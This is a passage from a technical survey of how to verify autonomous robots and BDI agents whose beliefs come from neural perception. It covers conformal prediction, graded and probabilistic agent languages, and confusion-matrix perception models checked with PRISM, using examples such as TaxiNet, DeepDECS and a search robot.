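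A different solution is to calibrate for every position the robot could be in. Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024) did this in *Perceive With Confidence* for a four-legged robot that walks through rooms full of chairs. A pre-trained network draws boxes around the obstacles, and calibration sets how much to enlarge them. In each of about 400 simulated rooms, they found the smallest enlargement that covered every chair from every position they sampled. Each room counts as one calibration example, scored by its worst view, so the guarantee doesn't depend on which route the planner picks. They also chose a cut-off strict enough to reach the target coverage for 99% of possible calibration sets, instead of only on average.

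The boxes had to grow by 0.73 metres for a guarantee of 85%. A comparison method that averaged over positions needed only 0.02 metres. In 30 arrangements of chairs in a real room, the robot with the larger boxes was safe in 90% of trials. With the smaller boxes, it mistook occupied space for free space in every trial and hit a chair in half of them. The guarantee covers rooms like the simulated ones, so the real trials fall outside it, though they are evidence that it carries over. It also assumes that the obstacles don't move.

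The robot can still move despite its large boxes because it combines them over time. Once one view shows that a patch of floor is free, the robot keeps that belief permanently. It can safely accumulate beliefs this way because all the views in a room are correct together in at least 85% of rooms. If coverage held only for single pictures, this would bring back the problem of repeated polling.

### Twenty steps at 95%

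Suppose an agent uses a fresh prediction set at each of 20 steps, and each set contains the true label with probability 95%. The union bound limits the chance of at least one miss to the sum of the separate risks, 20 × 5% = 100%, so it guarantees nothing. If the errors were independent, all 20 sets would contain the true label only 36% of the time, as on the warehouse path.

The designer can again divide the acceptable risk, which gives each of 20 steps an error level of 0.05/20 = 0.0025. With 500 calibration pictures, the cut-off is then the score at position ⌈501 × 0.9975⌉ = 500, which is the largest, so one badly classified calibration picture can make every set contain nearly every label. For 30 steps, the formula gives position 501, but there are only 500 scores. The standard rule in this case is to set q̂ to infinity. Every set then contains all the labels, so coverage is 100% but the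 sets give the agent no information from its camera.

Calibrating on whole runs avoids the division. An engineer records 500 complete runs, gives each the largest nonconformity score that occurred in it, and takes the 476th smallest of these. In 95% of new runs, every set from start to finish then contains the true label. The runs have to be exchangeable with each other, but the steps within a run may depend on one another in any way. The price is that each run counts as only one example, and its worst moment sets the cut-off for all its other moments. (Some methods instead adjust the cut-off while the robot operates. According to *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts* (2023), these provide coverage over the long term but lose the guarantee at each step.)

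*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) reduces the effect of a run's worst moment on the error bounds. Perception errors often depend on where the system is; a racing car's laser scanner, for example, is less accurate near corners. The method divides the state space into regions and gives each run one score per region, which is its largest error while it was there. Each region then gets its own error bound, and the method divides the total allowed probability that a bound fails among the regions. The union bound therefore adds risks over a few regions rather than every time step.

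They then use reachability analysis, which computes a set containing every state the system could be in at each step, allowing for any perception error up to the bound for the current region. In at least 95% of runs, all the perception errors stay within their bounds, so the true path stays within these sets. If the sets also avoid every unsafe state, those runs are safe. This is a world-level guarantee that needs an accurate model of how the system moves but no model of the camera.

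Both of their tests were simulations, with 4,000 runs each. They compared their method with one by Cleaveland and colleagues that sets a separate bound for each time step. Smaller reachable sets make it easier to show that a system avoids danger.

| | Regions | Time steps |
|---|---|---|
| **Mountain Car** (a car uses a camera to climb a hill, 90 steps) | | |
| Total size of the reachable sets | 4.360 | 5.508 |
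| Test runs within the error bounds | 95.2% | 94.2% |
| Verification time | 256 hours | 48 hours |
| **Racing car** (one-tenth scale, laser scanner, 50 steps) | | |
| Total size of the reachable sets | 2.456 m² | 2.469 m² |
| Test runs within the error bounds | 97.5% | 94.6% |
| Verification time | 213 hours | 196 hours |

The Mountain Car sets were a fifth smaller but took more than five times as much computation. The reduction required seven regions; with only two or three, the sets were larger than the best ones from the comparison method. For the racing car, the difference in size was negligible, but the method proved that the car stays about 21 centimetres from the walls, against 20 for the best comparison result. Geng and colleagues had 1,500 calibration runs for Mountain Car, and dividing the error level over all 90 steps would have required at least 1,799 to get any finite bound.

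They also avoid the mismatch that affects the TaxiNet shield. The car's controller is fixed, they collect the calibration runs with that same controller, and they use the error bounds only in the proof, so the car drives the same way before and after calibration. An agent that draws its beliefs from prediction sets lacks this advantage, because changing the cut-off changes what it believes and therefore where it goes.

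For the search robot, engineers could combine calibration on whole missions with Dixit and colleagues' approach. They would photograph all nine squares from every position the robot might use, in 500 buildings, and score each building by its worst picture. In 95% of new buildings of the same kind, every prediction set would then contain the true label, whatever route the robot took. In those buildings, if the robot recorded a square as empty only when it believed `no_human`, it would never mark an occupied square as empty or report a person who wasn't there. It might still not find the person. If the worst pictures make the sets so large that they almost always include "person", the robot will keep every square open and never finish its search.

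## Graded and probabilistic beliefs in agent languages

A prediction set can contain more than one possible answer, but once a Gwendolen agent has drawn a belief from the set, it treats that belief as true. Some agent languages instead store each belief with a number for how certain the agent is. A plan can then treat a square that is almost certainly clear differently from one that is probably clear, and the agent can calculate how sure it is that twenty squares are all clear.

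Agent designs differ in what they attach degrees or probabilities to. *Graded BDI Models for Agent Architectures* (Casali, Godo and Sierra, 2005) attaches a degree to each belief. *AgentSpeak(PL)* (Silva, 2011) adds a Bayesian network to a BDI language. A Bayesian network is a set of variables with tables that give the probability of each variable's values, depending on the values of other variables. *Managing Different Sources of Uncertainty in a BDI Framework* (Bauters, McAreavey and colleagues) gives a weight to every state the world might be in. It extends CAN (Conceptual Agent Notation), a compact language for defining exactly how a BDI agent runs. *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* (Izzo, Qu and Veres, 2018) presents LISA (Limited Instruction Set Agent), a system that keeps every belief true or false and attaches probabilities to the arrival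 of percepts.

### Writing a degree

In the graded BDI model, (B clear, 0.99) means that the agent believes the square is clear with probability at least 0.99. A possible world is a complete description of how things might be, so in each one the square is either clear or blocked. The degree of B clear is defined as the total probability of the worlds in which the square is clear. The statement "`clear` is probable" can therefore take values between 0 and 1, while `clear` itself is only true or false.

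Casali and colleagues reason about these values in Łukasiewicz logic, where truth values are numbers from 0 to 1 and "x implies y" has the value min(1, 1 − x + y). This value is 1 exactly when y is at least x, so the formula "0.99 implies B clear" expresses the lower bound. They add axioms that make the degrees of belief obey the laws of probability.

Desires and intentions carry degrees too. In their example, an agent chooses a holiday for someone who wants to rest and see new places. It scores each destination by

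r × (d + (1 − c)) / 2

where d is the strength of the desire, c is the cost on a scale from 0 to 1, and r is the agent's degree of belief that the trip will satisfy the desire. For Cumbrecita, d is 0.9, c is 0.67 and r is 1, which gives 0.615. Villa Gesell is cheaper, with c at 0.58, but r is only 0.48, so it scores 0.317.

Gluz and Jaques, in *A Probabilistic Implementation of Emotional BDI Agents*, print AgentSpeak(PL) code for a robot vacuum cleaner. In the same syntax, a designer could describe the search robot's camera, which reports a person in 90% of the squares that contain one and in 5% of those that don't:

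```
%person(true,false) = [0.11, 0.89].
%camera(true)  | person(true)  = 0.9.
%camera(false) | person(true)  = 0.1.
%camera(true)  | person(false) = 0.05.
%camera(false) | person(false) = 0.95.
```

The percent sign marks a probability, and the vertical bar means "given". In the first line, the chance of a person being in this square before the robot looks is about one in nine. Lines starting with a dollar sign can add utilities, which are numbers for how good each outcome is.

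In the extension of CAN, the agent's epistemic state gives each possible world an integer weight. A higher weight means a more plausible world, and 0 means that the agent knows nothing about it. The strength of a statement is the highest weight of any world where it is true. The agent believes a statement if it is stronger than its negation.

Izzo and colleagues wrote a LISA program for an unmanned boat that searches for mines. One line reads:

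```
Sea state is too high. {[],[0.5,10,0]}
```

The empty brackets mean that the percept doesn't depend on any other belief. The three numbers mean that it arrives with probability 0.5, after a delay with a mean of 10 reasoning cycles and a variance of 0. Designers use a similar notation for the feedback an action sends to the agent, such as success or failure. When the percept arrives, the agent believes outright that the sea is too rough.

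### When new evidence arrives

AgentSpeak(PL) recalculates every probability in the network whenever the agent gains a belief whose name matches one of the variables. If the search robot's camera reports a person, the agent adds `camera(true)`, and the probability that a person is there rises from 0.11 to 0.69.

This works only if the network has separate variables for the sensor's report and the fact it reports. The vacuum cleaner's network has no variable for the report. When the vacuum cleaner perceives dirt, its plan adds the belief `dirty(true)`, which sets the variable for the dirt itself, so the network treats the dirt as certain even if the sensor is faulty.

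The vacuum cleaner also adds hypothetical evidence. To estimate how bad it would be if someone stepped on it, its plan adds `smash(true)`, reads the utilities, replaces the belief with `smash(false)`, and reads them again. The totals are 10 and 172, and the robot sounds its alarm because the difference is large. But the agent briefly holds a false belief, and another plan could react to it before the first plan removes it. This can happen because AgentSpeak(PL) runs on an extension of Jason, an interpreter that carries out one action from one intention in each cycle.

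In the approach of Bauters and colleagues, each new piece of information is a statement with a weight, and the agent adds that weight to every world in which the statement is true. The order of the reports does not affect the result. Suppose every picture of a warehouse square carries a weight of 2. After ten pictures that show the square clear, the worlds in which it is clear have a weight of 20. If someone then puts a box there, ten pictures of the box make the weights equal, and the agent believes neither that the square is clear nor that it is blocked. It believes the square is blocked only after the eleventh picture.

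The rule suits independent reports about something that doesn't change, but frames from one camera are not independent, and a warehouse floor changes. Researchers are still developing this approach. *An Algebraic Structuring of Epistemic States for BDI Agents in Uncertain Environments* (Costa, 2026) presents a doctoral project on it.

The graded BDI model specifies the least about belief revision. In the 2005 version, a percept enters as a belief with no degree attached, which in this logic makes it certain. Casali, Godo and Sierra, in *A graded BDI agent model to represent and reason about preferences*, give each percept a degree that depends on the perception. But a degree is a lower bound, so if the agent holds (B clear, 0.99) and then receives (B clear, 0.4), the first bound still holds. If it receives (B ¬clear, 0.6) instead, its beliefs become inconsistent, because the two probabilities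 would sum to more than 1. Casali and colleagues leave belief revision to further research.

A belief in LISA is either on or off, with no degree to revise. A percept turns it on, and the absence of that percept or a later percept can turn it off.

### A guard is still a yes or no

An agent language with graded beliefs needs a rule for deciding whether a belief is strong enough for a plan to run. In the later graded BDI model, a plan is feasible only if the agent's belief in its precondition reaches a set threshold. In the extension of CAN, a guard holds if the agent believes the statement more strongly than its negation, by any margin. AgentSpeak(PL) allows triggers and tests on probabilistic beliefs, but the agent in its vacuum cleaner example tests utilities. It cleans only if finding dirt raises its total utility by more than 50, and in the example the total rises from 116 to 172.

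Graded beliefs still need a threshold, but moving it from the abstraction layer to the plan has some value. The warehouse robot needed separate true-or-false beliefs for entering a square and for mapping it, whereas one graded belief serves both plans, and each plan sets its own threshold. The program can also combine degrees of belief before it tests them, which it cannot do once each has become a yes or no.

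The holiday agent goes further by taking doubt into account in its scores, without any cut-off on belief. Villa Gesell would score higher only if the agent's degree of belief in Cumbrecita fell below about 0.52.

Bauters and colleagues also let a guard compare two statements. A plan could require `clear(1) > clear(2)`, which holds if the agent has more reason to believe the first square is clear than the second. Their language also distinguishes `¬clear`, which holds if the agent believes the square is blocked, from `not clear`, which holds if the agent either believes the square is blocked or has no view. In Gwendolen, `~B clear` holds in either case.

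### Twenty squares under three rules

Suppose again that the warehouse robot gives each of twenty squares a degree of 0.99 for being clear. The degree for the whole path depends on how the language combines the degrees for the squares. The table shows three rules, each applied repeatedly to an increasing number of squares.

| Rule | Degree for two statements with degrees r and s | 2 squares | 20 squares | 100 squares |
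|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | min(r, s) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Product | r × s | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.37 |
| Lower bound | max(r + s − 1, 0) | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0 |

The minimum comes from possibility theory, which grades a statement by how surprising it would be for the statement to be false. A path is blocked if any of its squares is blocked, and this is exactly as surprising as a blockage on the least certain square. The weights in the extension of CAN behave the same way. If each of twenty squares has a "clear" report of weight 3, the world in which all are clear has a weight of 60, and the most plausible world with a blocked square has a weight of 57. The margin is 3, as it would be for a path of one square or 2,000.

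This makes sense when the degrees are orders of magnitude. Bauters and colleagues note that their weights can be turned into infinitesimal probabilities, which are smaller than any ordinary positive number. Twenty times an infinitesimal is still infinitesimal, whereas twenty times 1% is 20%.

In the holiday example, Casali and colleagues assume that resting and seeing new places are independent for each destination, and add a rule that multiplies the two degrees. For Villa Gesell, 0.8 × 0.6 gives the 0.48 in the score above. But someone who spends the week sightseeing may rest less, so the true probability of both could be as low as 0.4. Because the assumption is a separate rule, a reader who doubts it can delete it.

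Without that rule, the lower bound still follows from their axioms, since it is a form of the union bound. For twenty squares, the bound is 1 − 20 × 0.01 = 0.80.

If the degrees are accuracy rates measured on test pictures, the lower bound is the correct rule for a guarantee, because it holds however the errors depend on each other. The product is right only if the errors are independent, which someone has to test. The minimum is the highest probability that the path could have of being clear, so a verifier who uses it as a guarantee can overestimate how safe the path is. However, the lower bound guarantees nothing for 100 squares, even though the path might well be clear.

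The graded BDI logic contains both the minimum and the lower bound, and a programmer can easily pick the wrong one. A guard that joins "B clear(1)", "B clear(2)" and so on with the minimum has the value 0.99, which means only that each square, taken separately, is probably clear. To express the belief that the whole path is clear, the programmer has to put the conjunction inside a single B, and the logic then guarantees only a value of at least 0.80.

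In AgentSpeak(PL), the answer depends on how the designer structures the network. If the twenty squares are not linked, the network gives 0.82. If they all depend on a shared variable, such as fog, the network can account for errors that occur together, provided someone has measured the error rates in fog and in clear air.

### What can be verified

The belief logic of the graded BDI model is proven sound and complete. From a finite set of graded beliefs, the agent can derive exactly those statements that hold under every assignment of probabilities that fits those beliefs. The proof covers the agent's reasoning about degrees of belief, but not what its plans will do. In *A Language for the Execution of Graded BDI Agents*, Casali, Godo and Sierra define how such an agent runs, step by step, which a verifier would need before checking its behaviour.

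Bauters and colleagues prove that a quicker revision method that works on formulas gives the same result as adding weights to every world. Gluz and Jaques work through two reasoning cycles of their vacuum cleaner agent and report no verification.

Izzo and colleagues designed LISA for verification. A LISA agent handles all its current events in each cycle, while Jason picks one. This removes two of the three choices that Jason leaves open, so there is less to model. The remaining choice is between plans that the same event triggers. The program is a Markov chain if every plan has a different triggering condition, and a Markov decision process otherwise. Both results require known probability distributions for the percepts and the action feedback.

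A translator turns the program into a PRISM model with one variable for each belief and one for each plan. Each plan's variable records how far the plan has got. The program for the mine-hunting boat has 10 plans, 3 logical rules, 4 percepts and 4 actions. If the boat has missed part of an area, it can go back at once or finish the mission first. Izzo and colleagues wrote one version that leaves this choice open and another that doesn't, and asked for the lowest probability of completing the mission within 100 steps.

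| | Markov decision process | Markov chain |
|---|---|---|
| States | 270,268 | 157,072 |
| Time to build the model | 38.1 s | 38.1 s |
| Time to check the property | 1.9 s | 2.1 s |
| Probability of completing the mission | 63.6% | 63.9% |

PRISM needs to build the model only once, so the boat could query it during a mission. The boat would start from its current beliefs, compute the probability of success for each available plan, and choose the best. If a current belief is false, the probabilities apply to a situation the boat is not in.

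The 63.6% is also a probabilistic guarantee about the boat's beliefs. The model has a variable for the belief that the sea is too rough but none for the sea itself. The 0.5 in the program is the probability that the percept arrives, not the probability that it is correct. `mission_complete` is likewise one of the agent's own variables, so a boat that sailed past a mine without detecting it would count as a success.

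A designer could get closer to a guarantee about the world in the same notation, because LISA lets the probability of a percept depend on other percepts. The program could include a percept "mine present" that no plan uses, and give "mine detected" a probability of, say, 0.9 when "mine present" is true. PRISM could then compute the probability that the boat finishes its mission with a mine undetected, though the result would be only as accurate as the 0.9 estimate.

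Archibald, Calder, Sevegnani and Xu also verify BDI programs quantitatively, but they assign probabilities to actions. In their 2023 study of quantitative verification and strategy synthesis, which starts from CAN, an action such as opening a door can have several outcomes, each with its own probability and changes to the agent's beliefs. The program doesn't fix which event, plan or intention the agent chooses, so it becomes a Markov decision process. PRISM or Storm can then compute the highest or lowest probability that the agent succeeds and find the choices that achieve it.

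Beliefs in this approach remain true or false. An outcome changes them directly, so when the door fails to open, the agent's beliefs record the failure. The model covers a robot whose gripper slips, but it covers one that wrongly believes the door is open only if the designer represents the door separately from the belief. Perception errors cause such false beliefs, so without that separate representation, the probability of success that the checker reports doesn't account for them.

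### The cost in states

Storing degrees of belief in the agent's state makes exhaustive checking much harder. The cruise control agent's four percepts produce 16 branches at each poll. If each percept had a degree on a ten-point scale, there would be 10,000. The weights in the extension of CAN have no upper limit, so an agent that keeps polling its camera can keep reaching new states, and an exhaustive search would not end. A verifier would have to cap the weights, which changes how the agent revises its beliefs.

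Even without a model checker, the agent needs a weight for every possible world, and twenty squares that are each clear or blocked make 1,048,576 worlds. Bauters and colleagues reduce the number of weights by dividing the beliefs into separate epistemic states. Their example is an agent with beliefs about its office hours, the fuel in its car and the rain, none of which affects the others. Giving each of the twenty squares its own state would leave only 40 weights, but the agent could then no longer represent that fog makes errors on neighbouring squares more likely to occur together. Bauters and colleagues also identify a restricted language in which revision stays fast, and say that it covers more than AgentSpeak normally allows.

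LISA avoids the problem by keeping degrees of belief out of the state. Changing a percept's probability from 0.5 to 0.37 changes the number on a transition but adds no new states. However, unless the agent queries its PRISM model, it has no access to these probabilities while it reasons, so its plans can't treat a doubtful percept differently from a reliable one.

### Where the numbers come from

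None of these designs requires anyone to measure the degrees. Casali and colleagues say they based the chances of resting at each destination partly on their personal views. The vacuum cleaner's program assigns a probability of 0.5 each to dirt and to being stepped on. The boat's program assumes that, when the sea is rough, the human operator will tell it to continue with probability 0.6 and to abort with probability 0.4. These examples illustrate a method, but a reader could easily mistake the 63.6% for a finding about boats.

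Rough numbers are often good enough for ranking options, as the margin between Cumbrecita and Villa Gesell shows. A system that only has to pick the more reliable of two reports can use weights that nobody has measured. But such weights don't give a failure rate, and a rule that lets a robot enter a square only at a degree of belief of 0.99 requires a definite meaning for 0.99.

The degree can instead come from a classifier that is calibrated near the plan's threshold, which the later graded BDI model allows because its degrees can depend on the perception. Suppose a verifier proves that the warehouse robot sets off only if its degree of belief that the whole path is clear is at least 0.99. The proof still needs the perception assumption that at most 1% of the paths given such a degree are blocked. Counting the blocked paths among them would jointly test the classifier's scores and the rule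 that combines them.

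## Carrying measured error rates into the proof

PRISM's 63.6% for the mine-hunting boat is a probability about beliefs. To compute a probability about the world, verifiers need a probabilistic perception model, which maps each true state to a distribution over perceived states and replaces the camera and the network in the proof. The system model then has separate variables for the true and perceived states. The agent's choices depend on the perceived state and its safety depends on the true one, so a model checker can compute the probability that the system actually fails.

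### From counted errors to a perception model

Păsăreanu and colleagues treated the aircraft's camera and TaxiNet as one sealed box and counted its errors. They ran the network on 11,108 labelled pictures from their industrial partner and entered the results in a confusion matrix, a table counting, for each true class, how often the classifier gave each answer. This is the matrix for the heading, with each count's share of its row:

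| True heading | Classified as straight | Classified as left | Classified as right | Pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 (0.675) | 2,139 (0.304) | 148 (0.021) | 7,035 |
| Pointing left | 91 (0.043) | 2,010 (0.957) | 0 (0) | 2,101 |
| Pointing right | 744 (0.377) | 211 (0.107) | 1,017 (0.516) | 1,972 |

If C[s, s′] is the number of pictures with true state s that the network classified as s′, the perception model is

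α(s, s′) = C[s, s′] / (total of row s)

For the first row, 4,748 / 7,035 = 0.675, and the other two counts give 0.304 and 0.021. Whenever the aircraft in the model points straight ahead, its controller receives "straight", "left" or "right" with these probabilities.

TaxiNet classifies 70% of the headings correctly overall, but it is right for 96% of the pictures in which the aircraft points left and only 52% of those in which it points right. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest that the camera's position may be the reason.

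Dividing by the row total also removes a problem with the conformal shield for TaxiNet, where the shield's own decisions changed the mix of pictures the aircraft met. In the test set, 63% of the pictures show a straight heading. The share in operation may be quite different, but the model computes which states the aircraft visits and uses the row for each one. Păsăreanu and colleagues still assume that the test pictures for each state are independent samples from the distribution the aircraft will meet in that state, and that this distribution stays fixed.

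They built a second, five-by-five matrix for the aircraft's distance from the centre line. Their model draws the two estimates separately, so it leaves out any tendency for the same image to cause errors in both. They note that a single matrix for all fifteen combinations of the two values would be more precise.

### The aircraft on the taxiway

At each step, the Markov chain for the whole system draws the two estimates from the rows for the true state, looks up the command for them in the controller's table, and moves the aircraft using a simple motion model. PRISM then computes the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway.

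Perception errors can combine to take the aircraft off the taxiway in three steps. The aircraft starts on the centre line, pointing straight ahead, so the correct command is to go straight. With probability 0.266 the command is to turn right, nearly always because the network places the aircraft correctly on the line but classifies its heading as left (0.842 × 0.304 = 0.256). A turn in this model also shifts the aircraft sideways by one band, so it is now to the right of the line and pointing right. It should turn left, but with probability 0.199 the command is to go straight, which takes it into the far-right band. There, with probability 0.172, the command is again to go straight, and the aircraft leaves the taxiway. The whole route has probability 0.266 × 0.199 × 0.172 = 0.0091. The corresponding route on the left adds less than 0.0001, because TaxiNet is much better at recognising that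 the aircraft points left than that it points right.

Păsăreanu and colleagues also tested a run-time guard, a check that each picture must pass before the controller may use the network's estimates. Using a separate set of 5,554 pictures, they searched the network's inner layers for patterns of values that occurred only when an estimate was wrong by more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. One pattern covered 755 pictures. If a new picture matches one of the selected patterns, the system rejects it and takes another, and after ten rejections in a row it aborts.

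Of the 11,108 pictures, 9,125 (82.1%) pass the guard. Among these, TaxiNet classifies 76% of the headings correctly, up from 70%, and 65.8% of the positions, up from 62.4%. Păsăreanu and colleagues rebuilt both matrices from the pictures that passed, reran the analysis, and plotted the results as curves. The values below, for 3 moves and for 29, are calculated using the code they print.

| Event | Moves | Without guard | With guard |
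|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the taxiway | 3 | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| Exceeds the heading limit | 3 | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| Leaves the taxiway | 29 | 21% | 14% |
| Exceeds the heading limit | 29 | 25% | 13% |

The guard raises accuracy by only a few points, but it roughly halves three of these risks because most failures require several errors in succession.

These are world-level probabilities, since the error states refer to the aircraft's actual position and not to the network's estimate of it. They are not estimates for Boeing's aircraft, because the model moves the aircraft by whole bands, so that a single mistaken turn from the centre line puts it up to 4.8 metres off course, and Păsăreanu and colleagues had not yet checked the model against hardware simulations. The comparison between the two columns is better evidence than either column alone. The method is also fast. PRISM answered each query for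 30 steps in a fraction of a second, because the size of the perception model depends on the number of states and not on the number of parameters in the network. The probabilities in the matrix are estimated from a finite sample, which the next section discusses.

### Choosing a controller to suit the errors

TaxiNet's guard discards doubtful images. A controller could instead keep them and act more cautiously. *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2024) presents DeepDECS, a method for designing such controllers. The method uses checks on the network to divide the test data, makes a confusion matrix for each part, and searches for the controller that performs best given those matrices.

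The first example is a mobile robot that meets another moving machine on its way between two points. At each waypoint, a neural network classifies the encounter as a collision course or not, and the controller decides whether to wait or go on. One check tests whether the network's confidence, after temperature scaling, is at least 0.8, and a second tests whether any small change to the input could change the answer. Using one check gives two matrices, and using both gives four.

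The table gives their counts for the confidence check on 49,000 test examples, 5,621 of which were collision courses. The last column comes from applying Bayes' rule to the counts, using their assumption that one encounter in four is a collision course.

| Network's answer | Check | Collision courses | Other encounters | Chance of a collision course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision course | passes | 2,302 | 1,266 | 82% |
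| Collision course | fails | 2,786 | 8,447 | 46% |
| Clear | fails | 353 | 8,571 | 10% |
| Clear | passes | 180 | 25,095 | 2% |

Without the check, the controller could distinguish only two cases, with chances of 57% and 4%. The check separates the trustworthy "clear" answers from those that are about five times as risky.

For the model, DeepDECS divides each count by the total for its true class, so that the four probabilities for a collision course add up to 1. (A worked example in the paper divides by the total within each matrix instead, which makes them add up to 2. Anyone who reuses those figures must first multiply them by the share of examples in that matrix.)

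The rest of the method has three steps:

1. An engineer writes a Markov chain of the robot in which the controller knows the true class.
2. A program adds variables for the network's answer and the check results. The true class stays in the model to determine whether a collision happens, but the controller's choices can no longer depend on it.
3. A search tries different controllers, and PRISM computes the safety and the journey time of each.

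In the robot's case, a controller is a set of waiting probabilities, one for each row of the table. Calinescu and colleagues varied each probability from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, which for four rows makes 14,641 controllers. They discarded those with less than a 90% chance of a collision-free journey, then kept every controller that no other beat on both safety and time. Using either check gave better trade-offs than using neither, and using both gave slightly better trade-offs than using one.

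The second example is a system that keeps a driver attentive while a car drives itself. A network trained on data from a driving simulator classifies the driver as attentive, semi-attentive or inattentive, and the controller chooses among the eight combinations of visual, acoustic and haptic alerts. The requirements limit total risk and total nuisance over a 45-minute trip. There were too many possible controllers to try them all, so a genetic algorithm searched for five hours on five processors. The confidence check did much better than the robustness check, and adding the robustness check to it made almost no difference.

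For comparison, Calinescu and colleagues designed controllers as if the network were always right. These controllers' predicted results differed considerably from their results under the full model. In the driver example, none of the predicted results met the two limits.

They also prove that adding a check can never make the best available controller worse, because a controller can ignore the result. But the proof treats the measured probabilities as exact. Each new check doubles the number of matrices and leaves fewer examples in each, and the "clear, passes" row already relies on only 180 collision courses. With a few more checks, the search could favour a controller that exploits chance patterns in the sample. Another of their theorems is safer to use. If no controller with perfect perception meets the requirements, no controller that relies on the network will either. An engineer can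 therefore test the ideal model before collecting any data, and drop the design if it fails.

The rest of the model needs as much care as the error rates. In the robot model that Calinescu and colleagues publish, the variable that records whether the robot is on a collision course changes only when the robot consults the network. If the robot waits because it is on a collision course, then looks again and finds the other machine gone, the variable keeps its old value and the model counts the robot's next move as a collision. *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (Fan and Lin, 2025) uses a similar model with a single two-by-two matrix and reports a 93.51% chance of avoiding a collision. Without these false collisions, the figure would be 98.7%. The error does no harm here because it makes the robot look less safe than it is, but PRISM would not have flagged an error that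 made the robot look safer either.

Calinescu and colleagues state that the guarantee covers only conditions like those in the test data. Their example is an outdoor vision system that was trained in summer and then has to work in snow.

### Error rates for a BDI program

Neither DeepDECS nor the TaxiNet study analyses a BDI program. Translating one into a Markov chain by hand would lose AJPF's main advantage, which is that it checks the agent's own code. *Two-stage agent program verification* (Dennis, Fisher and Webster, 2018) extends AJPF to build the model from the program and pass it to another checker.

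In the first stage, AJPF runs the program through every possible outcome and records the states and the transitions between them. The simulated environment makes its random choices through a new Java class, which holds a list of options and their probabilities. In an ordinary run, the class picks one option at random. Under AJPF, it makes the checker explore every option and label each branch with its probability. In the second stage, the tool exports the labelled graph as a Markov chain, which PRISM analyses.

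Their example is an unmanned aircraft whose Gwendolen program has three plans. One of them makes the aircraft take evasive action when, while airborne, it comes to believe that a collision is coming. Its radar reports a real threat 90% of the time. Dennis and colleagues checked two properties:

**B** collision → ◇ **A** evade

□ (**P** collision → ◇ **A** evade)

The first is a property of the agent's beliefs, which AJPF could check alone and which holds in every run. In the second, **P** means that a collision threat exists in the environment, whether or not the agent has perceived it. PRISM computed a probability of 0.9 for this property, which falls short of 1 because of the radar.

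A larger version, with an air traffic control agent and 22 plans, gave the same probability of 0.9. The probability of the opposite outcome, in which a threat exists and the aircraft never evades, was 0.1. AJPF took between 1 and 19 seconds to build models of 16 to 408 states, and PRISM took about 1.3 seconds on each.

The answer of 0.9 equals the input because, in these programs, the sensor has one chance to report a threat and never gives a false alarm, and the evasive action always works. Dennis and colleagues reasonably present this match as evidence that the translation is correct. Combining the two stages is more useful when errors interact with the program's logic, as they do for the search robot on nine squares.

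Suppose the person is equally likely to be in any square, and the robot stops at the first sighting and never revisits a square. An environment written with the new class could return sightings with the error rates of the robot's camera. The table compares those rates, in the first column of figures, with those the same camera might have at a stricter threshold.

| Outcome | 90% detection, 5% false alarms | 80% detection, 1% false alarms |
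|---|---|---|
| Finds the person | 74% | 77% |
| Reports a person in the wrong square | 19% | 5% |
| Leaves, believing the area is empty | 7% | 18% |

These figures can help a designer choose a threshold, which the theorem that assumed correct sensors could not do. The stricter setting finds the person slightly more often but abandons them more than twice as often, so the choice depends on what happens after a false report. If a second team checks every reported square and the search then resumes, the more sensitive setting is probably better.

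### Errors that last

These calculations all multiply probabilities from one moment to the next, which is correct only if the errors are independent. A camera that misses 5% of pedestrians misses the same one in three successive pictures with probability 0.05³ = 0.000125 if the misses are independent. If a single cause, such as low sun, produces all three misses, the probability can be as high as 0.05, which is 400 times greater.

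Errors will probably last, because a trained network normally gives the same answer to the same picture, and two pictures taken a tenth of a second apart are nearly the same. The bands in the TaxiNet model are another cause. The network's distance estimate is wrong by 1.2 metres on average and each band is 3.2 metres wide, so an aircraft that stays near the edge of a band may get the wrong class many times in a row.

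The size of the effect depends on how likely one error is to follow another. Every row of the table uses an error rate of 5%. The last column applies to the thruster monitor described earlier, which takes ten readings a second and raises an alarm after three low ones in a row.

| Chance that the next reading is wrong after a wrong one | Chance that three given successive readings are all wrong | Average time between false alarms |
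|---|---|---|
| 5% (independent) | 0.000125 | 14 minutes |
| 20% | 0.002 | 1 minute |
| 50% | 0.0125 | 16 seconds |
| 90% | 0.0405 | 25 seconds |

False alarms are rarer in the last row than in the one above because the errors come in fewer, longer runs. The confusion matrix would be identical in all four rows, so testers who draw separate pictures at random, as the method requires, can't tell which row applies to their system.

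The probability of the route off the taxiway, 0.0091, depends on the errors being independent. It includes a factor of 0.172 for the third and last wrong command. If whatever caused the second wrong command always caused the third as well, that factor would be 1 and the probability about 0.053. The guard depends even more heavily on independence. A picture fails the check with probability 0.179, so in the model the chance of ten failures in a row is about 1 in 30 million. Păsăreanu and colleagues cite this very small probability of aborting as a sign that the fail-safe works well. But the system takes the ten pictures in quick succession from almost the same place. If the first fails because of glare, the rest will probably fail too, and the aircraft could abort far more often than in the model.

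Persistent errors can make a system safer than independent ones would. If the person the search robot is looking for is in the last square, the camera has to avoid a false alarm in the eight squares before it. With independent errors, the chance of at least one false alarm is 34%. If the false alarms all occurred in the same 5% of buildings, it would be 5%. Assuming independence therefore underestimates the risk when safety depends on a later reading correcting an earlier one, and overestimates it when a single error is enough to cause the failure. It underestimates the risk for the taxiing aircraft, the retrying guard and the three-in-a-row filter.

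A Markov chain can represent lasting errors if the modeller adds their cause as a variable. For example, the state could record whether there is glare, with a probability that glare continues from one step to the next and a separate confusion matrix for each case. Watson and colleagues already use separate perception models for different lighting conditions. To count how often one error follows another in the same state, testers would need recorded runs instead of shuffled pictures. Until they have those counts, a cautious verifier can treat any run of misses as a single event with a probability of 0.05. This bound holds whatever causes the misses, but it does not fall when the agent looks again.

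## When the error rates are uncertain or change

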